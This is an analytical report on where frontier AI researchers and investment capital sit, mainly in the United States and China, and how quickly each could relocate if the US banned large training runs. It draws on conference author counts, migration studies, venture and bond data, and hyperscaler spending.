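A developer that moves abroad also needs people who know how to train a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* found in September 2026 that 41% of the leading AI researchers it traced worked in China and 34% in the United States. Yet the five developers with the most computing power for frontier work at the end of 2025 were all American. Both can be true because the count covers people who publish at a conference, and frontier developers keep much of their work secret. There is no list of frontier researchers, so every estimate of where they work starts from a group that is easier to find.

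### Four ways to count researchers

Analysts usually identify leading AI researchers by their papers at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which accepts about a quarter of submissions. They look up where each author of an accepted paper, or a sample of these authors, studied and now works. The conference is annual, so the results are fairly easy to compare over time. But this method includes a student with one good theoretical paper and may miss an engineer who has spent three years keeping large training runs from crashing.

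In 2025, companies built most notable AI models, but the leading institutions at NeurIPS were all universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from that year, of which companies working alone made 87 and universities working alone made one. The developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) ranks Peking University first at NeurIPS, Tsinghua University second and South Korea's KAIST third. Google had been first in 2022. It may have fallen partly because it now publishes less, which would not indicate how many researchers it employs.

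Some analysts count only each paper's first author, who usually did most of the work and is often a doctoral student. This stops papers with long author lists from dominating the count, but those are the papers that describe frontier models. DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors in total, of whom a first-author count would include at most seven.

Career data cover far more people. Zeki, which supplies the AI Index with its figures, identifies people by their public output, such as research, datasets and new models, and tracks their moves between countries. This is the only one of the four methods that can show moves as they happen, though people may take months to update their profiles. It doesn't single out people with frontier experience.

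The contributor lists that some developers publish with their models come closest to identifying the leading researchers. But each developer decides whom to include, so someone who helped for a week may appear next to someone who led the project. A developer can also stop publishing names at any time.

### The samples from 2019 and 2022

MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, ran the best-known conference counts, using the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports samples of 675 authors from 175 papers in 2019 and 867 from 186 in 2022, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

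In 2019, US institutions employed 59% of the sampled researchers and Chinese institutions 11%. The American lead depended on foreign students. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that people with undergraduate degrees from other countries produced two-thirds of the top papers at US institutions. Most of them had come for graduate school, and 88% of the Chinese researchers who finished graduate school in the United States stayed there to work.

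By 2022, the share of researchers with first degrees from China had risen from 29% to 47%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The share working in the US had fallen to 42%, and the share working in China had reached 28%. Researchers had also become less mobile, with 42% working outside the country of their first degree, down from a little over half in 2019.

MacroPolo recorded both where each researcher was located and where their employer had its headquarters, so someone at Tencent's American office counted toward the United States by location and toward China by employer. The choice between these measures changes the results greatly for data centers but much less for researchers. Of the researchers in the 2019 sample with first degrees from China, 34% were in China and 37% worked for Chinese institutions.

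MacroPolo also looked at a more select group, researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, which it called the top 2%. The United States was by far their most common workplace in both 2019 and 2022. The two years are hard to compare because only 0.5% of submitted papers were chosen for oral presentation in 2019, compared with 1.8% (190 of 10,411) in 2022. Any change in countries' shares could be due to the less selective standard in 2022.

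### The newer counts

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment continued MacroPolo's work with a much larger sample. They used AI tools to process career histories from OpenReview, the website where authors submit papers to NeurIPS, and traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference.

China's share of top AI talent rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The 2022 figures differ slightly from MacroPolo's, well within its margin of error, probably because Ma and Yang used a larger sample for that year as well. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* puts the 2022 sample at 3,153 authors.

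The conference had 9,617 authors in 2022. If the traced authors are typical, the number working in the United States nearly doubled in three years, from about 4,500 to 8,800, while the number working in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400. The American share fell only because the number in China grew faster, so the decline doesn't mean that researchers left the United States.

The traced authors may not be typical, since they are the 40% who had filled in their profiles properly. China leads by 6.4 points among them. For the two countries to be level overall, the United States would need this lead among the other 60%:

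$$\frac{0.4 \times 6.4}{0.6} \approx 4.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

The Economist counted first authors at the same conference in March 2026 and found that 2,152 worked in China and 1,810 in the United States, according to results reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). With 5,823 accepted papers, those are 37% and 31% of all first authors. This count seems to cover nearly every paper, so incomplete profiles probably don't explain China's lead, which is almost the same as in the other count, though neither count includes unpublished work.

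Even on these figures, researchers are much more evenly spread than computing power. If ten other countries divide the remaining 25.2% equally, the Herfindahl index is:

$$H = 0.406^2 + 0.342^2 + 10 \times 0.0252^2 \approx 0.288$$

That is equivalent to about 3.5 countries with equal shares, compared with 1.7 for Epoch AI's cluster data.

The AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, including an 80% fall in the last year. This implies that arrivals were still at about 55% of their 2017 level in 2024, then dropped to 11% in 2025. Late updates to people's profiles might explain part of the latest drop, but probably not most of it.

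The 89% drop is in arrivals and doesn't show that more researchers are leaving. More researchers still moved to the United States than left it in 2025, though the net inflow had fallen by 92% from its 2022 peak. Stanford HAI puts the latest net inflow at 26, averaged over twelve months. If that is a monthly figure, the United States gained about 310 researchers in a year, on top of the 220,520 already there.

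A website that uses MacroPolo's name also publishes recent numbers, but they seem too unreliable to use. Archive MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* puts the share of top researchers that China retains at 11%, down from 16%. The Carnegie Endowment puts it at 69%, and even MacroPolo's own 2019 sample gave 34%. The 11% matches the share of all researchers who worked for Chinese institutions in 2019, so the site may have confused the two measures. Its figures also differ from page to page.

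### Why the United States leads on some counts and trails on others

| What the count covers | Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors, small random sample | 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| NeurIPS authors, small random sample | 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| NeurIPS authors with full career histories | 2025 | 34% | 41% |
| NeurIPS first authors | 2025 | 1,810 | 2,152 |
| AI authors and inventors in career data | 2025 | 220,520 | not covered |
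| Notable AI models | 2025 | 50 | 30 |

The AI Index states that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but its data leave out China. The data therefore show only that the United States is ahead of India, Germany and the other countries included, and they can't contradict the conference counts.

City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in Western countries. If the first authors counted by The Economist follow the same pattern, about 1,100 of those in China and 1,270 of those in the United States have finished studying, which would put the United States ahead again. China's lead at the conference may therefore come mostly from students. They will have more experience in five years, but they would be less useful than experienced researchers to someone trying to replace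 a frontier team next month.

Broader publication counts disagree on whether China has more AI researchers than the United States. City AM cites Digital Science data that put more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes a different report, which counted 52,000 researchers in China in 2024 and found the country still catching up with the United States. Such counts depend heavily on the threshold for inclusion. MacroPolo noted that China's share of research tends to rise as the number of citations a paper needs to qualify falls.

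The last row of the table, the most relevant to frontier training, shows the United States ahead, and the estimates of computing use show a larger lead. Most people with experience of the very largest training runs probably work for American companies, though some are based in London or Zurich. In the wider pool of potential recruits, which the conference counts measure better, China is at least level with the United States.

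It is also easy to mistake a stock of people for a flow. The Carnegie Endowment reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. This sounds like one year's migration, but it appears to be the number of researchers who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there. According to Hindustan Times, 5,903 of the traced researchers had a Chinese first degree, which gives:

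$$0.406 \times 10{,}280 - 5{,}903 \approx -1{,}729$$

Many of the moves behind this number happened ten or twenty years ago. The study's ratio of 30 to 1 also counts researchers by where they are now, regardless of when they moved. For every researcher of American origin in China, there are 30 of Chinese origin in the United States. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* says the one American made "the reverse move", which makes the ratio look like a measure of current migration.

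This also explains how arrivals in the United States could collapse while the share of its workforce with Chinese degrees has risen 4 percentage points since 2022. Most of these researchers came before the recent visa restrictions and research funding cuts. If arrivals stay low, the conference counts will show it only after several years.

### Who stayed and who left

The best evidence on departures is Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), which follows up on MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 researchers. In that sample, 100 researchers had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions. Six years later, 87 of them were still at US institutions, 10 were at Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

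The period included visa delays, criminal cases against Chinese scientists that often collapsed, and nearly three years of pandemic travel restrictions. Despite all this, the average rate of departure was low:

$$1 - 0.87^{1/6} \approx 2.3\% \text{ a year}$$

With only 100 people, the true share of similar researchers who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The follow-up also can't detect anyone who left and came back. Neither problem changes the main result that a large majority stayed.

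The few researchers who leave can still matter a great deal, though a founder counts the same as a doctoral student in a headcount. Two of the ten founded companies in China, and two became leaders at large technology firms there. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models.

A June 2026 study of DeepSeek by Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution seems to show the opposite pattern, but everyone in it had contributed to a Chinese company's models, so a high share of returnees is unsurprising. Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% had ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them went back too. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and tracked who left, which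 is the better design for estimating a rate of departure.

Younger researchers may be less settled. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers in the student's circle stay in the United States and 30% return to China. This is one person's impression, but it fits Ma's account of a narrowing pay gap and a growing number of good jobs at Chinese AI companies.

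This is weak evidence about how researchers would respond to a sudden ban. In 2019–2025 the United States was the best place to do frontier research, and that was a major reason to stay. A ban on frontier training would remove that reason for the people who care most about this work, so 2.3% a year is probably too low a forecast of departures. But people would still have other reasons to stay, including families, houses and the many other well-paid jobs in AI. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 were professors and 6 were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, most of whom could carry on much as before. A developer could also have its staff build products, train smaller models and serve customers while it waited for the ban to end.

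In 2020, MacroPolo estimated that if the United States expelled every researcher who originally came from China, it would lose 29% of its top researchers and its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. MacroPolo assumed that all of them would return to China. After a training ban, only researchers whose right to stay depended on a job that no longer existed would have to leave, and those who left could go to any country that would admit them.

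### How many people a frontier model takes

DeepSeek's papers are the only detailed public record of a frontier team over time. The first five papers name 223 people between them, and all seven name 356, of whom 31 appear on every paper. These counts include some people who have since left and probably some who contributed little, but they exclude unlisted support staff. A reasonable estimate for DeepSeek is therefore a few hundred contributors, with a core of about thirty. The larger American developers probably have bigger teams, since they train bigger models and run more experiments.

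If each of the five best-supplied American developers had between 300 and 1,000 people with real frontier experience, the total would be 1,500 to 5,000. The per-developer figures are guesses, but even 5,000 people would be only about 2% of the AI workforce that Zeki finds in the United States. A destination would need to attract only a few hundred people who already work together, and a single government program could provide visas for that many.

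The group is just as concentrated geographically. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs less than an hour's drive south. Peking University and Tsinghua are next to each other in Beijing. Researchers in such places can change employers without moving house, which spreads know-how between local firms and makes leaving the area less attractive. This concentration also means that if one city collapsed as a research center, most of the field's experienced people could be looking for work at once.

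Domestic training can reduce a developer's dependence on returnees. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, as had 10 of the 31 in the core team. A country with strong universities and a committed employer can therefore produce many of its own frontier researchers. But the 80 who had spent time at American institutions were the most cited group, and the data can't show how well DeepSeek would have done without them. AI systems also do a growing share of the research, so headcount may become a weaker measure of what a team can do.

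### How quickly people could move

A researcher who already has the right to work at the destination can move in a few months, after giving notice, finding somewhere to live and perhaps persuading a partner to come. One who needs a visa may have to wait most of a year. About two-thirds of the NeurIPS researchers who work in the United States took their first degree in another country. Many of them presumably hold a foreign passport and so could move to at least one country without a visa.

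Visa fees are a weak barrier for frontier developers. Stan reports that the US government has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers. For all 356 DeepSeek authors, that would come to $37 million, or about 0.1% of the cost of Stargate Abilene, but it would be a serious obstacle for a university that wanted to hire the same people. Shares in the employer are often more effective at keeping staff, because people who leave early lose some of their shares. Chinese AI and chip firms have been giving engineers shares for this reason. If a ban made an American developer's shares fall sharply, its staff would lose less by leaving.

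A government can also stop people from leaving. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) describes Chinese rules under which citizens who violate export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security can lose the right to leave for months or years. These rules are narrower than a general travel ban on AI researchers, but nobody can be sure how officials will interpret "technological security", so they may deter people who have broken no law. They would make leaving China much slower than leaving the United States, unless Washington adopted similar rules.

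Moving a working team is harder because its knowledge is spread over many people. Suppose that training a model takes $m$ separate skills, that $k$ people have each skill, and that each person moves with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the new team has every skill is:

$$P = \left(1 - (1 - p)^k\right)^m$$

If a team needs 20 skills, three people have each one, and half of the staff move, the chance that the movers cover every skill is 7%. It rises to 53% if five people have each skill, or to 85% if three people have each skill but 80% of the staff move. These inputs are invented, and real colleagues don't decide independently. Friends follow each other, and a respected leader can persuade a whole group to leave or stay. Still, the calculation shows why half of a team may produce much less than half of its output, at least until new recruits fill the gaps.

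No one has measured how fast a frontier team could re-form after a ban. These estimates are a matter of judgment:

| What moves | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher who can already work at the destination | 1–3 months | Notice period and family |
| A researcher who needs a visa | 3–12 months | The visa |
| A core group of about 30 | 6–12 months | Agreeing on an employer and a country |
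| A team of several hundred at its old pace | 1–2 years, possibly longer | Replacing those who stay behind |

DeepSeek's experience supports the last row to some extent. It gained 133 authors in about a year while its core of 31 stayed the same. A relocated core could probably recruit at a similar rate in a place with good local candidates. South Korea and Singapore have risen in the NeurIPS rankings, and AI World also singles out the AI university that Abu Dhabi set up in 2019. A few whole firms have changed country faster than this, but they were smaller than a frontier developer.

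The share of people who would leave is more uncertain than the time they would need. An estimate of 5% to 40% of frontier staff in the first year of a strict American ban seems defensible. The low end is about twice the ordinary rate of departure, and the high end is for a case in which most of those who care mainly about frontier work leave as soon as they can. If everyone expected the ban to last six months, the share would be near or below the bottom of the range.

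Researchers would usually be ready before the computers, because moving a team and training some replacements takes less time than building a new cluster. Researchers would be the bottleneck only if a large cluster were already available abroad and the ban ruled out remote use.

New recruits respond faster than established staff. Arrivals fell from 55% to 11% of the 2017 level in one year, whereas 13 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers left over six years. A student who has not yet started a doctorate has no shares to lose, no team to break up and often no family to move, so a restriction would probably first affect where next year's graduates apply.

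## Where AI capital comes from and how fast it could shift

Money crosses borders more easily than chips or people do, but much of the money behind frontier AI has already been spent on buildings, committed under signed contracts or invested in shares of particular firms. How quickly it could leave a country depends on which of these forms it takes. A team that re-formed abroad would have to pay for a new cluster, and Stargate Abilene cost about $32 billion.

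### Who pays for frontier AI

Venture capital is the most often cited source of AI funding. Investors buy stakes in private companies, which spend the cash on chips, staff and rent. Once a company outgrows private investors, it can sell shares to the public. Hyperscalers have mostly paid for data centers with earnings from their other businesses, but they now borrow a growing part of the money. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a government's savings, usually buy stakes alongside private investors. Governments also help directly through grants, cheap loans and tax breaks.

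In 2026 the best-known venture rounds are much smaller than what the largest companies spend themselves:

| Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Venture rounds of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $237 billion | January–May |
| Share sales by SpaceX and Anthropic | about $182 billion | June and November |
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion | Full year, planned |
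| Chinese AI capital expenditure | $139–160 billion | Full year, forecast |

Adding up the rows would count some money twice. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI early in the year. OpenAI can spend that money on renting data centers, and the owners of those data centers report their cost as capital expenditure.

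### What the venture figures count

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* is the most careful country comparison. It uses deal records from the data company Preqin, covering more than 33,000 AI firms since 2012. The analysts identify AI firms by Preqin's industry categories and an automated keyword search of company descriptions. By this method, AI firms raised $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital.

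| | Received by AI firms there | Supplied by investors there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $194 billion (75%) | $124 billion (56%) |
| European Union | $15.8 billion (6%) | $14.5 billion (7%) |
| China | $13.9 billion (5%) | $17.2 billion (8%) |
| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion (5%) | $20.7 billion (9%) |

The Herfindahl index is about 0.57 by recipient country (equivalent to 1.7 countries with equal shares) and 0.34 by investor country (equivalent to three), if we treat the EU as one country and divide the remainder equally among ten others. The firms are about as geographically concentrated as the training clusters, but the investors are more spread out.

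Foreign investors must therefore already be paying for a good part of American AI. The two columns aren't quite comparable, because the analysts found no investor country for about $36 billion and left it out of the second one. Suppose that all of this money was American, and that American investors put every dollar into American firms. Foreigners would still have supplied (in billions of dollars):

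$$194 - (124 + 36) = 34$$

That is 18% of what the American firms received. If none of the missing money was American, the minimum rises to $70 billion, or 36%. The true amount would be higher in both cases because American investors also buy into firms abroad.

These minimums depend on a crude rule, though. The OECD divides each deal equally among its investors' countries, because the records rarely give each investor's contribution. In OpenAI's early 2026 round, Amazon committed $50 billion, Nvidia $30 billion and the Japanese company SoftBank $30 billion. The rule would assign half of this $110 billion to Japan, although SoftBank committed only 27% of it.

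The five largest deals of 2025 came to nearly $63 billion. If the rule understated the American part of those deals by as much as in this example, the US share of investment would be about 62% instead of 56%. Foreign money would still matter, but less than the headline gap of 19 percentage points suggests. Some of the "foreign" money may also be American, since about 2% came from investors registered in the Cayman Islands, a tax haven.

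### A few deals decide the result

In the OECD's data, the median deal in 2025 was $5 million, while the average was $35.8 million. Deals of more than $100 million made up about 73% of the total value. Three deals accounted for about half of the UK total, so the UK's share could easily have been 3% if their timing had been different.

The American share was even higher in GlobalData's figures for early 2026, but these cover all venture capital, not just AI, so they aren't a direct update of the OECD's 75%. GlobalData, another company that tracks deals, found that the United States had 81% of the world's venture capital by value between January and May but only about 30% of the deals, according to Funds Society. China had 7% of the value and 23% of the deals. The average American deal was therefore about nine times the size of the average Chinese one.

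OpenAI raised $122 billion in this period, Anthropic $95 billion in two rounds, and xAI $20 billion, for a total of $237 billion. GlobalData's world total isn't in the article, but if it was $400 billion, taking out these four rounds would reduce the American share to:

$$\frac{0.81 \times 400 - 237}{400 - 237} \approx 53\%$$

With a world total of $600 billion, it would be 69%. Either way, three companies accounted for a large part of the American lead in that period, and a government that attracted one of them would immediately raise its country's share.

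Broad totals for AI investment include a lot of work unrelated to frontier training, so someone interested in frontier training may prefer to look only at the companies that do it. In the OECD data, for example, AI firms in health care and biotechnology raised $20 billion. Anthropic, xAI and the French developer Mistral fall under "IT infrastructure and hosting", which raised $109.3 billion, but that category also includes Databricks, which mainly sells data software.

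### Most of the money never appears in venture data

Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) describes the gaps in a similar dataset from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The dataset leaves out companies' internal spending, listed companies, debt and grants. About 40% of deals have undisclosed amounts, which CSET estimates from comparable deals. Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory, two of the five developers with the most computing power, hardly appear in such data because their listed parent companies fund them.

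Public share sales are missing too. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic's listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to raise $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. About $1.9 billion of the public sale went to the founders for shares they sold. Together, the public and private sales would leave Anthropic with roughly $105 billion, enough for three clusters like Stargate Abilene.

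The largest omission from venture capital totals is the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the four biggest spenders' plans for 2026 from their October reports: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, up from $640 billion in January and close to the $725 billion that Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter earnings. That is nearly three times what AI firms worldwide raised in venture capital in 2025.

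Not all of this spending is for AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure. The figures also classify spending by the company's nationality, not by where the money goes, so a data center Alphabet builds abroad counts as American spending.

### From cash to debt

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centers with cash from their operations. In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in operating cash and spent $556.9 billion on capital goods, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). This was the first time since 2011 that their capital spending had exceeded their operating cash. They also paid $50.6 billion to shareholders, which they had to cover from savings, borrowing or share sales.

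The shortfall will probably last. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that the ratings company S&P expects six American companies, these five and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Free cash flow is the operating cash a company has left after capital expenditure.

Sources disagree on how much the five largest hyperscalers have borrowed. The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports $370.7 billion in bonds by 4 November, using LSEG data, while *KI-Anleihen* (2026) cites a count of $277 billion by 11 November from the ratings company Fitch. The five companies' capital expenditure for the year should reach $772 billion, so bonds would cover 48% of it by LSEG's count and 36% by Fitch's. Goldman Sachs's estimate of about 35% is consistent with Fitch's count, but JPMorgan's estimate of $368 billion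 in bonds from global AI giants is closer to LSEG's.

EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also mentions a wider Federal Reserve measure, which includes more borrowers and is above $680 billion. Some borrowing does not appear in a hyperscaler's own accounts. For example, Meta will provide 20% of the $41 billion for data centers in Louisiana and Texas and then lease them, so other investors have to provide about $33 billion.

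Foreign lenders supply part of the debt. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers sold $48 billion of bonds in European currencies in 2026, more than three times the 2025 amount. European pension funds and insurers often buy bonds in their own currency, though the currency alone doesn't prove that a buyer is European. As with venture capital, a country can depend on foreign money even if all the firms that spend it are based there.

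### What China spends

Venture capital data make China look much further behind the United States in AI investment than it is. American AI firms received 14 times as much venture capital as Chinese ones in the OECD's 2025 figures, but the ratio for capital expenditure is closer to 5 or 6 to 1.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that China's AI capital expenditure will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, or 15–20% of the American level. According to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), the estimate covers 13 listed companies. If so, it excludes ByteDance and Huawei, which are unlisted and among China's most important AI companies, so the true total is higher.

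A Chinese research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank, argues that the gap is narrower. In The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026), the team estimates that China will spend $220 billion in 2026 and the United States $840 billion. But $60 billion of the Chinese total is for training and running models, which the American total doesn't seem to include, since the five largest US hyperscalers and SpaceX account for about $860 billion in capital expenditure alone. China's $160 billion in capital expenditure would be 19% of the American figure, which agrees with Rhodium Group's estimate.

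The best estimate of Chinese capital expenditure in 2026 is therefore $140–160 billion. This excludes the $60 billion because much of it probably pays for the use of data centers already counted in capital expenditure.

State money is harder to separate from commercial money. The Chinese government has put more than $150 billion into chips since 2014, an average of about $12 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of the capital expenditure expected in 2026. That money went to chip companies, but the state also owns the main telecommunications operators and the largest banks, whose spending and loans can look commercial even when the government encouraged them.

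Chinese companies are running short of money as well as chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan on capital goods, more than in all of 2025, and had negative free cash flow of 69 billion yuan, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Revenue from Chinese AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's AI capital expenditure, according to Rhodium Group. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

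Logan Wright of Rhodium Group thinks financing will probably matter more than export controls in the long run. Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*, quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models". Wright's view is less convincing in the short run, because China's government could lend its companies another $50 billion quite quickly but couldn't buy them $50 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

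### How fast each kind of money can shift

OpenAI's latest funding round gives some idea of how fast investors can act. Investors wired the first $11 billion in early November 2026, a little over a month after talks began, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The full round's backers included SoftBank and a group from the UAE. A new developer in another country would probably need longer, because OpenAI is famous and already has many investors.

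These times are rough judgments for money going to another country after a restriction:

| Form of the money | Likely time | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cash a fund has not yet promised to anyone | 2 weeks to 3 months | Finding and checking a firm |
| New money from a sovereign fund | 1–6 months | Government priorities and review abroad |
| Cash in a developer's own account | Days, if the firm may train abroad | It can move only with the firm's consent |
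| New bonds | 2–8 weeks | Lenders' confidence |
| A hyperscaler's budget for next year | 3–12 months | Available sites and existing orders |
| Signed purchase contracts and leases | 1–5 years or more | The terms of each contract |
| Money spent on a building | Does not move | The building |

An investor can sell a listed share in seconds, but the sale takes no money out of the company because another investor buys the stake. Anthropic holds the $105 billion it raised by selling shares, whoever owns those shares next year. If the United States banned training on its own soil but not abroad, Anthropic could spend this cash on a cluster in Norway. If the ban covered American companies everywhere, the money could reach a foreign developer only after Anthropic had returned it to shareholders and they had invested it there.

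Existing debt is committed for even longer. About 61% of the hyperscalers' 2026 borrowing runs for more than seven years, and 28% for more than twenty. If a lender sells its bonds, the borrower still keeps the cash. Funds that track a bond index also have to buy more of a company's bonds as it borrows more, so some money would keep flowing to the hyperscalers automatically.

Existing commitments make a hyperscaler's budget less flexible than it looks. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that hadn't started. Together these equal more than five years of its capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, though they also cover energy and inventory. The contracts oblige Alphabet to pay, but some may let it change where its purchases are delivered. Servers and networking equipment, the easiest purchases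 to send elsewhere, made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter.

Investors can also withdraw without sending their money anywhere else. OpenAI first wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $15–20 billion. In early October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, but by early November they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Investors grew more cautious partly because they feared new limits on American data centers after the midterm elections and doubted whether AI spending would pay off.

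This is the closest thing to a test of how investors respond to the prospect of a restriction, and there is little sign that they rushed to fund developers elsewhere. The test is weak because nobody had banned anything and the elections had just taken place. But a real ban would also reduce the value of American AI shares, leaving investors who held them with less money to invest in foreign replacements. Investment could stay low for a long time. Venture investment in AI fell by half between 2021 and 2023 and took another two years to recover.

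### What slows a shift

Governments can delay or block foreign investment in sensitive companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has 45 days to review a deal and up to another 45 to investigate it, after which the president has 15 days to decide. In the United Kingdom, an investor generally needs approval before buying more than 25% of a company in a sensitive sector such as AI. The first review takes up to 30 working days, and a full assessment can add 75 more.

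Such reviews would slow the purchase of an existing laboratory more than the construction of a new data center, which usually attracts less scrutiny of this kind. They also let the host government set conditions. For a developer leaving the United States, the destination country's review matters most, and a government that wanted the developer could approve the deal quickly.

Outbound limits restrict what a country's investors may fund abroad. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bans most American investment in Chinese developers that train models with more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and requires investors to report some smaller cases. It doesn't cover allied countries, so an American fund could back a new laboratory in France or Canada. To stop this, the US government would have to extend the rule to its allies. Even then, it would have little control over the investors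 outside the United States who supplied roughly 40% of AI venture capital in 2025. China has stricter controls. Companies there must register large investments abroad or get approval for them, and the government limits how much money they can take out of the country.

Loan contracts can restrict the movement of AI capital as much as any law. A bank that finances a data center usually takes the building, the equipment and the tenant's lease as security. The owner then needs the bank's permission to ship the chips abroad, and would probably have to repay part of the loan first. Ordinary hyperscaler bonds impose fewer restrictions because they are backed by the whole company's credit, so Amazon could redirect next year's spending without asking its bondholders. The smaller companies that rent out AI chips depend more on secured loans and would find it harder to move.

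The Gulf's sovereign funds look like natural backers for a displaced developer. They have a lot of money, need few people's approval to invest it, and already invest in American AI. Humain, a Saudi company, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026, 15% of that round. But Epoch AI points out that the war with Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Governments repairing their own infrastructure may not want to pay for a cluster in Finland.

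The hardest part of moving uncommitted money is finding a firm that can use it. In 2025, all the AI firms in the European Union together raised $15.8 billion, about an eighth of OpenAI's March 2026 round, and Mistral's largest round was €1.7 billion. DeepSeek was reportedly close to raising $12 billion in October 2026, but American investors probably couldn't take part. If someone offered Mistral $50 billion tomorrow, it could order chips and hire people, but it would still have to wait for a data center with electricity.

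Even the richest firms run into this limit. Microsoft had the money and more demand than it could serve. It still spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter of 2026, partly because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Chinese companies had the same problem after the November rule on remote access. Within weeks, Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware, at least 30 billion yuan, to Chinese suppliers, according to Mint's *China’s AI race*. Alibaba and ByteDance were reviewing their budgets too. But Chinese chipmakers were already struggling to meet demand, and Tencent's total spending was likely to fall in 2027.

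## A worked estimate of moving frontier training out of one country

Suppose that from 1 January 2027 the United States forbids any training run of more than $10^{26}$ calculations on its soil. American companies may still train abroad, and the export rules of November 2026 stay as they are. The limit is a fifth the size of the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about $5 \times 10^{26}$. GPT-5 would have been legal if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ is right. Companies could still serve customers and run most of their experiments in the United States.

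A developer that wants to do its largest runs abroad needs a site, chips, people and money at the same time, so the slowest of these sets the date:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{site}},\; T_{\text{chips}},\; T_{\text{people}},\; T_{\text{money}})$$

| Input | US share | Herfindahl index | What could move in the first year | Time to move enough for one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered sites and training clusters | about 75% | 0.59 | Almost nothing | 2–3.5 years, plus about a year to fill |
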